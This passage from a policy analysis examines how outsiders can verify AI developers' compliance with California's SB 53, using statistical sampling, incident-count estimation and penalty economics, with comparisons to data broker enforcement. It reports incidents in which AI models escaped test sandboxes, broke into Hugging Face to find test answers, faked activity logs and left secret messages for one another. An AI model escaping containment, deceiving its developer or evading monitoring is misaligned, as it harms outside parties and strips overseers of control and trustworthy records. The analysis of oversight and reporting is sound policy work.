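| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The evaluators | Only if they may speak |
| A committee reviewed the model before release | Minutes, staff | No, barring a leak or a court case |
| Security of model weights | A security inspection | No, though a theft could disprove it |
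| Summary of risk from internal use | Logs, staff, New York's copy from 2027 | No |

The internal-use summaries are the hardest to check, because outsiders can't read them or test the models they describe. The few Cal OES staff who may see a summary are given nothing in it to check it against. A data broker's website figures are at least public, as is the registry that contradicts some of them.

### How many statements to check

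A system card for a new model can contain hundreds of statements, and few checkers have time to test them all. They can instead test a random sample and calculate what finding no false statements in it would imply about the rest.

If 5% of the statements in a report are false, the chance that 59 statements chosen at random are all true is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The chance is even lower if the error rate is higher. So a checker who tests 59 randomly chosen statements and finds them all true can reject an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.1%. If one statement in the sample is false, the checker can reach the same conclusion only with a sample of 93 and a plan that allowed for one failure from the start.

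The calculation assumes that the checker listed every statement first and picked from the list at random. Checkers who choose whatever is easiest to test will mostly learn about release dates and public scores. The calculation also assumes that the checks always catch a false statement. If they catch only half of them, the sample has to grow from 59 statements to 119.

Statements with no second source cause more trouble than either of these. If a report has 200 statements and nobody outside the company can test 60 of them, the checker has to draw the sample of 59 from the other 140. If the whole sample holds up, probably fewer than 5% of the 140 are false, which means six at most. But all 60 untestable statements could also be false, so the error rate could be as high as 33% (66 of the 200). A checker should therefore publish the number of untestable statements next to the result.

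The calculation also treats all statements as equally important. A report with 200 statements and an error rate of 4% contains eight false ones. Errors about which languages a model supports matter much less than errors about its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It therefore makes sense to check every statement that the decision to release the model depended on, and to sample only from the rest.

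## Finding incidents that were never reported

Random sampling can test the statements in a safety report, but it can't reveal incidents that the developer left out. Outsiders can see when a data broker's count is missing, but they can't tell when a developer's incident report is missing because they don't know how many to expect.

Researchers also can't test AI companies the way they tested data brokers, by sending each one a request so that they knew it had received at least one. Nobody can responsibly cause a critical safety incident at an AI company to see whether it gets reported to the state. An outsider has to wait for evidence from someone who saw a real incident or suffered its effects.

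### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers can lawfully leave some incidents unreported because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four categories of incident. The last column shows how each applies to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

| Category | Harm or risk required | Hugging Face intrusion |
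|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Losses far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
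| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No actual harm, but materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights as such unless someone got hurt, even if the model were the most capable in the world. Losses of intangible property count toward the billion-dollar threshold, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

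The intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the models, but without an injury that wasn't enough to require a report.

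Only the deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law and AI analysis, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide it into three elements and find each uncertain. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

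When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means available. Later evidence points towards deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a METR report that found OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that the developer relies on is hard to see as anything other than deceptive.

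The evaluation element also seems to favour reporting. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. An April test that KQED also describes is a clearer case for exclusion, because a researcher asked an early form of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed-off system, which it did.

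Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the risk somewhat, and that a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass injury. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident arguably involved both. It is unclear whether models capable of the Hugging Face break-in make a disaster on the law's scale materially more likely, and a developer could conclude in good faith that they don't.

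The state's answer was also no. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow didn't say which part of the definition the incident didn't meet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replied by listing the thresholds as she understood them: computing power, spending, death or injury to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage. Neither of them mentioned deception in that exchange. The Assembly's background paper and KQED's article also omit the deception category from their summaries of the law.

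So it is unclear whether Cal OES ever considered the one category that might have applied. Snow also spoke before METR's report came out in late August. In September a Cal OES spokesperson correctly told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but that doesn't explain why this incident wasn't.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. If officials there read the definition as Cal OES did, developers won't have to report a repeat of the incident in those states either.

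### Disclosures that the law did not require

The public learned about the intrusion because the victim, Hugging Face, detected it. Hugging Face shut the attack down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement five days later. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the company calling the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident".

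Other disclosures followed. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company did the review because of OpenAI's incident. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Before Meta's disclosure, KQED had cautioned in July that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose.

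In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover this incident or the ones at Anthropic and Meta.

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably help the state more than anything it would receive under SB 53. She may be right, since a report under the law can be little more than a date and a short statement. The developer need not explain how it detected the incident, how long that took or whether anything similar had happened before.

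But a company that volunteers information also decides how much to volunteer. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and its witness at the hearing said the company didn't want to mark its own homework. The investigators' access covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the models did, but not of what OpenAI knew and when, which matters most for a reporting duty. The Attorney General's investigation may provide that evidence.

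Another problem with relying on goodwill, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

### Proposals to widen the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. It did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

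OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because it doesn't require an injury or a billion-dollar loss. It would also cover near misses, because it includes the word "could". It might not cover the hijacked German website if no confidential information was at risk. It also wouldn't clearly cover another incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

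It is less clear whether OpenAI wants developers to have to report what their monitoring finds. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes OpenAI's request as going beyond reporting. Monitoring would help, since a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. But the state could still learn nothing unless the law also required a report.

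Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could give OpenAI an advantage over smaller competitors, who would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He added that the requirements might still be necessary. This objection applies more to monitoring, which OpenAI describes as expensive, than to reporting, which mostly involves filling in a short form.

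Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test, under which developers would report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if it harmed no one. They argue that the current law gets the order wrong, because a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to file the report that would help the state assess them.

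The drawback of their test is that a developer can more easily dispute whether an event was unexpected than whether it injured someone. They suggest authorizing an agency to write and revise the detailed rules, which would leave less room for dispute.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, leaving little time to pass anything. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) still listed wider incident reporting among its recommendations, and Singer and colleagues wrote that California needed to make sure the government received enough information on serious incidents.

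### Three causes of silence

If Cal OES has no report from a developer, the developer may have had no incidents. Otherwise, the law didn't require a report, the developer didn't know about the incident, or the developer knew and didn't file.

Under Cal OES's interpretation, SB 53 did not require a report in July. Victims and journalists can reveal incidents like this, as Hugging Face and Reuters did. California's data breach law also requires hacked companies to disclose certain breaches, whether the hacker was a person or a model. One of Anthropic's three cases involved a model that wasn't a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages reports about such models. Finding incidents that developers didn't have to report can show that SB 53 is too narrow, but not that anyone broke it.

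A developer that doesn't know about an incident isn't breaking the reporting rule, because the 15 days start when it discovers the incident. Anthropic found one case for every 47,000 logs it reviewed. If it hadn't reviewed them, it could have truthfully told the state that it knew of none. Victims are well placed to reveal incidents that developers haven't reported, but they may not know whose model was involved. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not that the agent was running on OpenAI's models.

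Developers' ignorance of incidents is a particular problem in the deception category, because if a model deceives its developer well enough, the developer's monitoring shows nothing unusual. The reports that Cal OES receives in this category will therefore come disproportionately from models that deceived their developers clumsily or from developers with good monitoring, so a careful company could easily file more reports than a careless one.

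A developer violates the duty to report only if it knows about a reportable incident and doesn't file. Victims can sometimes reveal the incident, but they can rarely show what the developer knew, which takes internal messages, logs or an employee's account. OpenAI's irregular activity in May shows how hard it can be to tell ignorance from concealment. A company may have seen a warning sign without understanding it, and an outsider who later learns of the sign can't tell how much the company understood.

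### Whistleblowers, the public and other regulators

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The law's new whistleblower protections apply to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. An engineer who notices strange traffic while maintaining a server may not qualify.

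A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Cal OES isn't a listed recipient, though the Attorney General may pass reports on to other state agencies.

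These protections are strongest when a developer has hidden an incident that it had to report, because failing to report it is a violation. Employees outside the safety team also have some protection, because SB 53 preserves their right under California's general whistleblower law to report violations. But an employee who wants to reveal an incident like the one at Hugging Face has less protection. If the developer didn't have to report the incident, there may be no violation to disclose, and the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger.

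Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and share the disclosures with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly briefing could come long after the 15-day reporting deadline. Still, once an employee has described an incident through this channel, the company will find it hard to argue that it hadn't discovered the incident.

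Members of the public can use the same confidential Cal OES portal as developers. The form requires the reasons an incident qualifies, which a victim may be unable to give. For example, Hugging Face could describe what the agents did to its servers, but it couldn't know whether they had deceived OpenAI. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

From January 2027, officials in New York and California could find some unreported incidents by comparing their incident files. But a company that decides an incident doesn't meet the definition in one state will probably decide the same in the other. European regulators may be more useful because the EU's code covers more kinds of harm. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the European Commission share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements.

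### What Cal OES has received

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She later asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the portal. Snow said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but gave no number. The agency does not appear to have published one since, and the public can't obtain the reports through a records request.

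Cal OES may know about incidents that developers never formally reported. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had spoken to law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. In November, the governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But its announcement doesn't list the incidents, so the public can't check how many were reportable or how many of them developers had reported.

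The first yearly summary, due from January 2027, may not clear this up, and the law doesn't set a deadline for it within the year. Cal OES must send the summary to the Legislature and the governor. It could leave out:

- incidents that fall outside the definition, including the one at Hugging Face if Cal OES keeps to its reading
- incidents that nobody discovered or reported
- reports from the public that Cal OES chose not to review, since the summary covers only incidents it has reviewed
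- incidents that posed an imminent danger, if developers told the police within 24 hours and assumed that this replaced the report to Cal OES
- details that could compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security

The summary must also be anonymous, which is difficult with so few developers. A sentence about a model that broke into an AI hosting company in July would identify OpenAI. Cal OES may therefore publish little more than totals, and even a total of zero wouldn't show that no incidents had occurred.

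The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly summary of whistleblower reports, also from January 2027. If it includes tips about unreported incidents but the Cal OES summary lists no incidents, legislators will at least know to ask why.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Researchers can use two lists of incidents from different sources to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists count fish in a similar way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch.

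Suppose developers file 12 incidents with Cal OES in one year, and researchers who don't know what was filed find 10 reportable incidents by talking to victims and following up tips. Four incidents are on both lists.

Developers reported four of the researchers' ten incidents, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 12 reports are 40% of the total, so the total is 30. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of incidents on both, which gives 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The two lists contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 are on neither.

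The simple formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small. Chapman's correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one at the end, which gives (13 × 11 / 5) − 1 = 27.6. The usual approximate 95% range around that estimate is about 14 to 41, but the lower end is impossible because the lists already contain 18 incidents. A single matching error also changes the estimate substantially. With three matches the simple formula gives 40, and with five it gives 24.

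Outside researchers can't make this estimate alone, because matching incidents requires names and dates, which the public summary won't contain. But they could give their list to Cal OES and ask only how many incidents it has on file and how many of those are also on their list. The answers would reveal little about any one company, unless all or none of the researchers' incidents were on file.

Both lists must use the same definition of a reportable incident. If three of the researchers' ten incidents weren't legally reportable, and developers hadn't filed them, those three should come off the researchers' list. The estimate then falls to 12 × 7 / 4 = 21. If the law doesn't cover incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, leaving them on that list would make developers look less compliant than they are.

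The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Publicity breaks that assumption, because after a news story researchers add the incident to their list and the developer comes under pressure to file. The disclosures of summer 2026 show how strong this connection can be. Anthropic searched its logs because of OpenAI's announcement, which followed Hugging Face's. A list of company disclosures and a list of press reports from those weeks would overlap heavily without either being close to complete.

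Suppose there were really 50 incidents in the invented example, and the press covered five of them:

| Incidents | Actual number | Filed by developers | Found by researchers | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the press | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Not covered | 45 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 30, but the true number is 50. Developers therefore reported 24% of the incidents, not the 40% the estimate implies. Three of the four matches come from the five publicised incidents, and dividing by this inflated overlap makes the estimate too low.

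Making a separate estimate for each group fixes the problem in this example. The formula gives 3 × 5 / 3 = 5 for the publicised incidents and 9 × 5 / 1 = 45 for the others. In practice the second estimate would be very unreliable, because it depends on a single match. One more match by chance would have halved it to 22.5.

The estimate could also be too high, because a developer might not bother to file an incident that state officials have already read about, which would reduce the overlap. But publicity seems more likely to encourage filing, since a company with a widely reported incident can expect someone to ask whether it filed. An estimate of 30 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. It also leaves out incidents that had no chance of getting onto either list, such as one in which a model deceived its developer, harmed nobody outside the company and was never caught.

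## Penalties and the decision to report

A developer that discovers an incident nobody else knows about has to decide whether to tell the state. In the simplest economic model, a company reports when its losses from reporting, including those from what the report reveals, would be smaller than the penalty for not reporting multiplied by the chance of being caught.

The model comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which examines how an authority should treat people who report their own violations. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the authority catches one violator in five. A violator who keeps quiet will pay $200,000 on average. If the authority charges slightly less than that to anyone who comes forward, violators will come forward. They still pay about as much on average, so the deterrent is about as strong, but the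 authority no longer has to search for the people who reported.

A company caught hiding an incident pays the fine and also bears the cost of the incident becoming public, which the simple version leaves out. Suppose an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it became public, and the fine for hiding it is $1 million. If the company weighed the $5 million against the fine alone, it would never report. But getting caught would cost it $6 million, so reporting is cheaper on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 83%.

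The model also represents a company as one calculating person. But a compliance lawyer may file a report simply because the law requires it, and a company may care more about its reputation than about any fine. Other companies break the rules by mistake.

### What silence costs a data broker

A broker that doesn't register owes $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year. It also owes the unpaid registration fees and the agency's reasonable expenses, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute.

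If registering cost only the $6,000 fee, a broker would save money by registering whenever its chance of getting caught was above 7.6% ($6,000 divided by the $79,000 it would owe if caught, which includes the fee). WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026) reports that the agency voted in August to raise the fee to $9,500. That raises the break-even chance to 11.5%, so a higher fee makes hiding slightly more attractive unless the fine rises too. Registering also costs more than the fee, because registered brokers have to process deletion requests from DROP, which remove data they could sell.

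Gueorguieva and colleagues found no fine for data brokers that fail to post their yearly request counts online, and the statute largely supports this finding. The $200 fine applies to a broker that fails to register "as required by this section", and the duty to post is in a different section. The CCPA has general fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for intentional ones, before adjustments for inflation. But these apply to violations of the CCPA, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.99.85* shows the posting duty in the Civil Code's separate title on data broker registration.

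There are two exceptions. The registration section itself requires the counts, so a broker that leaves them off its registration form arguably hasn't registered as required. And a broker that handles the data of at least 10 million Californians has a similar posting duty under the CCPA, so the general fines could apply to it.

Most brokers therefore face no fine for leaving the counts off their web pages, and the model predicts that none of them would post. Yet 54% posted at least one count in 2025. Habit, legal advice and reputation must account for much of that, which is encouraging for AI reporting. The model better explains the brokers that posted nothing. Many of them apparently gave counts for the same year to the state when they registered, where a fine might apply, although they may also have done so because the registration form prompts them for the figures.

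### What CalPrivacy has pursued

The agency began a sweep for unregistered brokers in October 2024. Its head of enforcement, Michael Macko, said it would seek the daily fines because letting brokers off would be unfair to those that had complied, according to the CPPA. These are the broker orders from July 2025 to August 2026:

| Date of order | Broker | Payment | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Accurate Append | $55,400 | Not registering |
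| November 2025 | ROR Partners | Fine | Not registering |
| December 2025 | Datamasters | $45,000 | Not registering |
| December 2025 | S&P Global | $62,600 | Not registering |
| June 2026 | WINR Data | $12,200 | Wrong answer and business name on the form |
| June 2026 | Clarivate | $10,800 | Wrong answer on the form |
| June 2026 | DR/Decision Resources, a Clarivate affiliate | $10,800 | Wrong answer on the form |
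| August 2026 | LocateSmarter | $116,490 | Registering late, and demanding partial Social Security numbers from people opting out |
| August 2026 | Cybba | $52,400 | Not registering |
| August 2026 | SalesIntel | $36,400, including a $6,600 fee | Not registering |

The dates come from CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*. The agency announced the two December settlements in January 2026 and the SalesIntel order in September.

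The payment was sometimes a lighter penalty than an order's other terms. Datamasters, which had sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions, had to stop selling Californians' personal information altogether, according to National Law Review's *Enforcement Under California's Delete Act, Full Steam Ahead* (2026). S&P Global, by contrast, had meant to register and believed that it had. It acted quickly once the agency contacted it, but still paid $200 for each of the 313 days it had been unregistered, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown*.

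The agency does not appear to have brought any of these cases over missing request counts. The closest it came was ordering three brokers to post their counts in future. Orrick's *CPPA fines data broker for failing to register under the Delete Act* (2025) describes such a term in the July 2025 order, and CalPrivacy (2026) announced another for Cybba. The third is in CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of SalesIntel Research, Inc* (2026), which contains no finding that SalesIntel had failed to post before. These orders give the posting duty some force, because the agency can go to court if SalesIntel, for example, ignores its order. But a broker must first face action for some other violation. S&P Global had posted figures for the wrong period, but the agency fined it for not registering.

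CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (September 2026) warns that a false entry draws a $200 fine for each day it stays in the registry, and that the law treats honest mistakes and lies the same way. In one example scenario, it tells a broker to ask whether it included its request counts in its registration, whether it posted them in its privacy policy and whether they were correct.

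If the agency applied this to request counts, it could start with the 115 brokers whose registry figures for 2024 conflicted with their websites. At $73,000 each for a full year, together they could owe up to $8.4 million. The agency would first have to show that the registry figure was the wrong one, and it might also have to defend its reading of the law. It argues that a broker with false answers on its form hasn't registered "as required", and that any other reading would be absurd. The three companies fined on that basis in June all settled, so they never contested that reading before a judge.

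### Whether the enforcement is weak

Loeb & Loeb's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers' Failure to Register* (2026) counts nine actions in the roughly 15 months from the start of the sweep to January 2026. By 17 November the total was 17, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The pace therefore rose modestly, from about 0.6 actions a month to about 0.8.

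The agency also began penalising more kinds of violation. Its June orders penalised false answers, and CalPrivacy (2026) announced that the LocateSmarter order was its first against a broker under both the CCPA and the Delete Act. LocateSmarter's payment was by far the largest in the table, even though only a handful of people had tried to opt out.

Seventeen actions are few compared with the number of brokers that may be unregistered. White reports in *CalPrivacy explores data broker enforcement uptick, EU adequacy prospects* that the agency said in May 2026 that thousands of brokers do business in California, while only 575 had registered. If 2,000 brokers are unregistered, the agency has caught fewer than 1% of them in two years, even assuming all 17 actions were for failing to register. That rate is far below the break-even chance of 7.6%.

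But public actions understate the risk. *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a "New Era of Privacy Enforcement"* (Whitelock and Mulligan, 2025) reports that the agency had hundreds of open investigations in September 2025. If 200 of them concerned unregistered brokers and all led to fines, the chance of a fine would be 10%, enough to justify paying the old fee but not the new one. Some of those investigations surely concern other businesses, so the true chance is probably lower. Macko told the agency's board in May that he was "not convinced" the registry was complete, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026).

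Registrations have risen, as would be expected if the penalties were a working deterrent. IAPP's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement* credits the agency's efforts with an increase from 459 brokers in June 2025 to more than 575 in February 2026. The June figure is hard to reconcile with the 522 brokers in the 2025 registry that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied, or with the 527 that Greisz counted in November 2024. Registrations rose by about a quarter between Greisz's count and autumn 2026, when roughly 660 brokers were registered. Fines may have caused some of that increase, but so may the publicity around DROP or the arrival of new brokers.

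"Weak enforcement" is therefore a good explanation for the missing website counts, since nobody appears to have been fined for them. It is a poorer description of the agency's work on registration, where the limit is partly in the statute. The same agency fined Hertz $1.55 million and FedEx $2.975 million under the CCPA in November 2026, but the Delete Act's daily fine can't take more than $73,000 a year from an unregistered broker, however large. (Fines for ignoring DROP requests can grow much faster, because the $200 applies to each request. A broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million.)

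### Who may sue

Gueorguieva and colleagues trace some of the trouble to a 2018 deal. Privacy campaigners had prepared a ballot initiative that would have let individuals sue companies for violations. The technology industry negotiated for the legislature to pass the CCPA instead, without a general right to sue. Individuals can sue over certain data breaches but must otherwise complain to the agency. The Delete Act doesn't add a right to sue brokers.

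The researchers want the legislature to let people sue and combine their claims. In the model, this would raise the chance of getting caught, because anyone who opens the privacy policy can see that a count is missing, while the agency has limited staff. Someone whose deletion request a broker ignored has an obvious grievance, but it is hard to say how a missing statistic harms any one reader, and so what that reader could claim. A fixed sum per violation would solve that problem, though it would also encourage lawyers to search hundreds of policies for small omissions.

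SB 53 has the same gap. Only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, so the Midas Project could publish its accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex but couldn't sue OpenAI for a penalty. Covered employees can sue, but only if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

### A ceiling of $1 million

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework.

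The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Unlike the Delete Act's fine, the penalty doesn't explicitly grow with each day of delay. If a court treated a missing framework as a single violation, a developer that was already late would have little financial reason to hurry.

The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller ones that breach their reporting duties, just as it sets none for data brokers that fail to post the required counts on their websites.

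The size of the fine probably matters least for public documents. If a well-known company releases a model without a report, journalists and watchdogs will notice within days, and the embarrassment may cost the company more than the maximum fine of $1 million. But incident reports are confidential, and outsiders rarely know that one is due. If a developer puts the chance of exposure at 10%, the maximum fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. The developer would weigh that against the investigations and lawsuits that a report might start.

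New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, but it rises to $3 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million in Europe for a breach that would cost it at most $1 million in California. The Commission can also fine a provider that responds to an information request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so it can penalise an incomplete answer without showing that anything dangerous happened.

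These penalties are all maximums. A $1 million penalty that a state regularly collects could influence developers more than a $600 million penalty that nobody expects the Commission to impose.

### False statements made in good faith

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

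Data brokers have no such defence. WINR Data, an Australian company, answered "yes" when the form asked whether it had sold or shared data with a foreign actor. It had misunderstood the term, which covers only the governments and companies of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of WINR Data PTY Ltd* (2026), the misunderstanding made no difference to its liability. Under a rule like SB 53's, WINR could have pleaded good faith, but it would also have had to show that overlooking a definition in the statute was reasonable.

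The difference between the two laws is partly justified. Whether a broker sold data to a Chinese company is a matter of fact, and a strict rule gives the broker a reason to check. But a statement that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon is a judgment about the future. If developers were penalized whenever such a judgment turned out wrong, they would write fewer of them, or vaguer ones.

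A drawback of the exception is that the Attorney General may need evidence of what the company knew, which is usually in internal messages. The exception covers only statements, not conduct. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI could argue that it reasonably believed it was complying with its framework. That might excuse its public statements about compliance, but it would not excuse skipping a safeguard if a court found that the framework required it.

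### The case against OpenAI

The Attorney General's investigation of OpenAI shows that a state may have little need for SB 53 to act against a developer. Cal OES had said that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but the state sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, much older laws that don't depend on whether a developer filed a report.

California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than the new law's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the 17,600 hacking actions cited in the Assembly's background paper separately, the maximum would be $44 million. A court might equally treat the whole intrusion as a few violations, so this example shows only that older laws can carry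 larger penalties than the new one. A nuisance claim can also lead to an order to stop or repair a harm.

The lawsuit therefore does not test SB 53's penalties, and the Attorney General does not appear to have brought a public case under that law. The lawsuit does show developers that an incident can be expensive even if they had no duty to report it.

### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

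Penalties could backfire, because a company that expects a lawsuit whenever it discloses an incident has a reason to disclose fewer incidents or to avoid looking for them.

CalPrivacy's June orders are small-scale examples. WINR told the agency about its own mistake on 2 April 2026, and its $12,200 fine equals $200 a day from 1 February to that date. CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of Clarivate Analytics (US) LLC and DR/Decision Resources LLC* (2026) applies the same calculation to two companies whose mistake Clarivate reported in late March. After January a broker can't correct a mistaken answer itself, so it has to admit the mistake to the agency to get it fixed.

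The agency was lenient in one respect, since it fined the companies only for the days before they came forward. Had it charged WINR for every day until the order in late June, the fine would have been $28,800. But staying silent might have cost WINR less than either amount. It would have paid nothing if nobody had noticed the mistake, and up to $73,000 if someone had found it at the end of the year. On those figures, reporting the mistake saved money only if the chance of discovery was above one in six.

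WINR and Clarivate had another reason to admit their mistakes, because the mistakes made them look worse than they were. The registry listed them as having sold or shared data with a foreign adversary when they hadn't. A broker that had wrongly answered "no" would not have had that reason to correct the record, even though that is the error the public most needs to hear about.

The OpenAI lawsuit is weaker evidence that penalties discourage disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so keeping quiet might only have delayed the discovery of OpenAI's role. Anthropic's disclosure was closer to a voluntary admission, since the intrusions it found in its own logs might otherwise never have become public. The next developer deciding whether to search its logs will care more about how the state treats companies in Anthropic's position than about the OpenAI lawsuit.

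Supporters of penalties can reply that SB 53 punishes a developer for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. This is true of the reporting duty, but an incident report could also reveal that the developer broke its own framework, which is a separate violation. Confidentiality helps by keeping the report from customers and competitors, but it doesn't guarantee that the Attorney General won't see it.

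Promising never to penalise a reported incident would remove that worry, but it would also give developers less reason to prevent incidents. Kaplow and Shavell instead propose a reduced penalty for those who report, which was just under $200,000 when the authority caught one violator in five. The penalty falls to $20,000 if the state would discover only one hidden incident in 50, which may be closer to the truth when a model deceives its developer and harms nobody outside the company. The reduction couldn't protect the developer from lawsuits by victims.

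SB 53 allows something similar, because the penalty depends on severity and the Attorney General can choose not to sue. But the law doesn't guarantee a discount in advance, so a developer with 15 days to decide whether to file can't count on getting one.

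## Adding independent auditors

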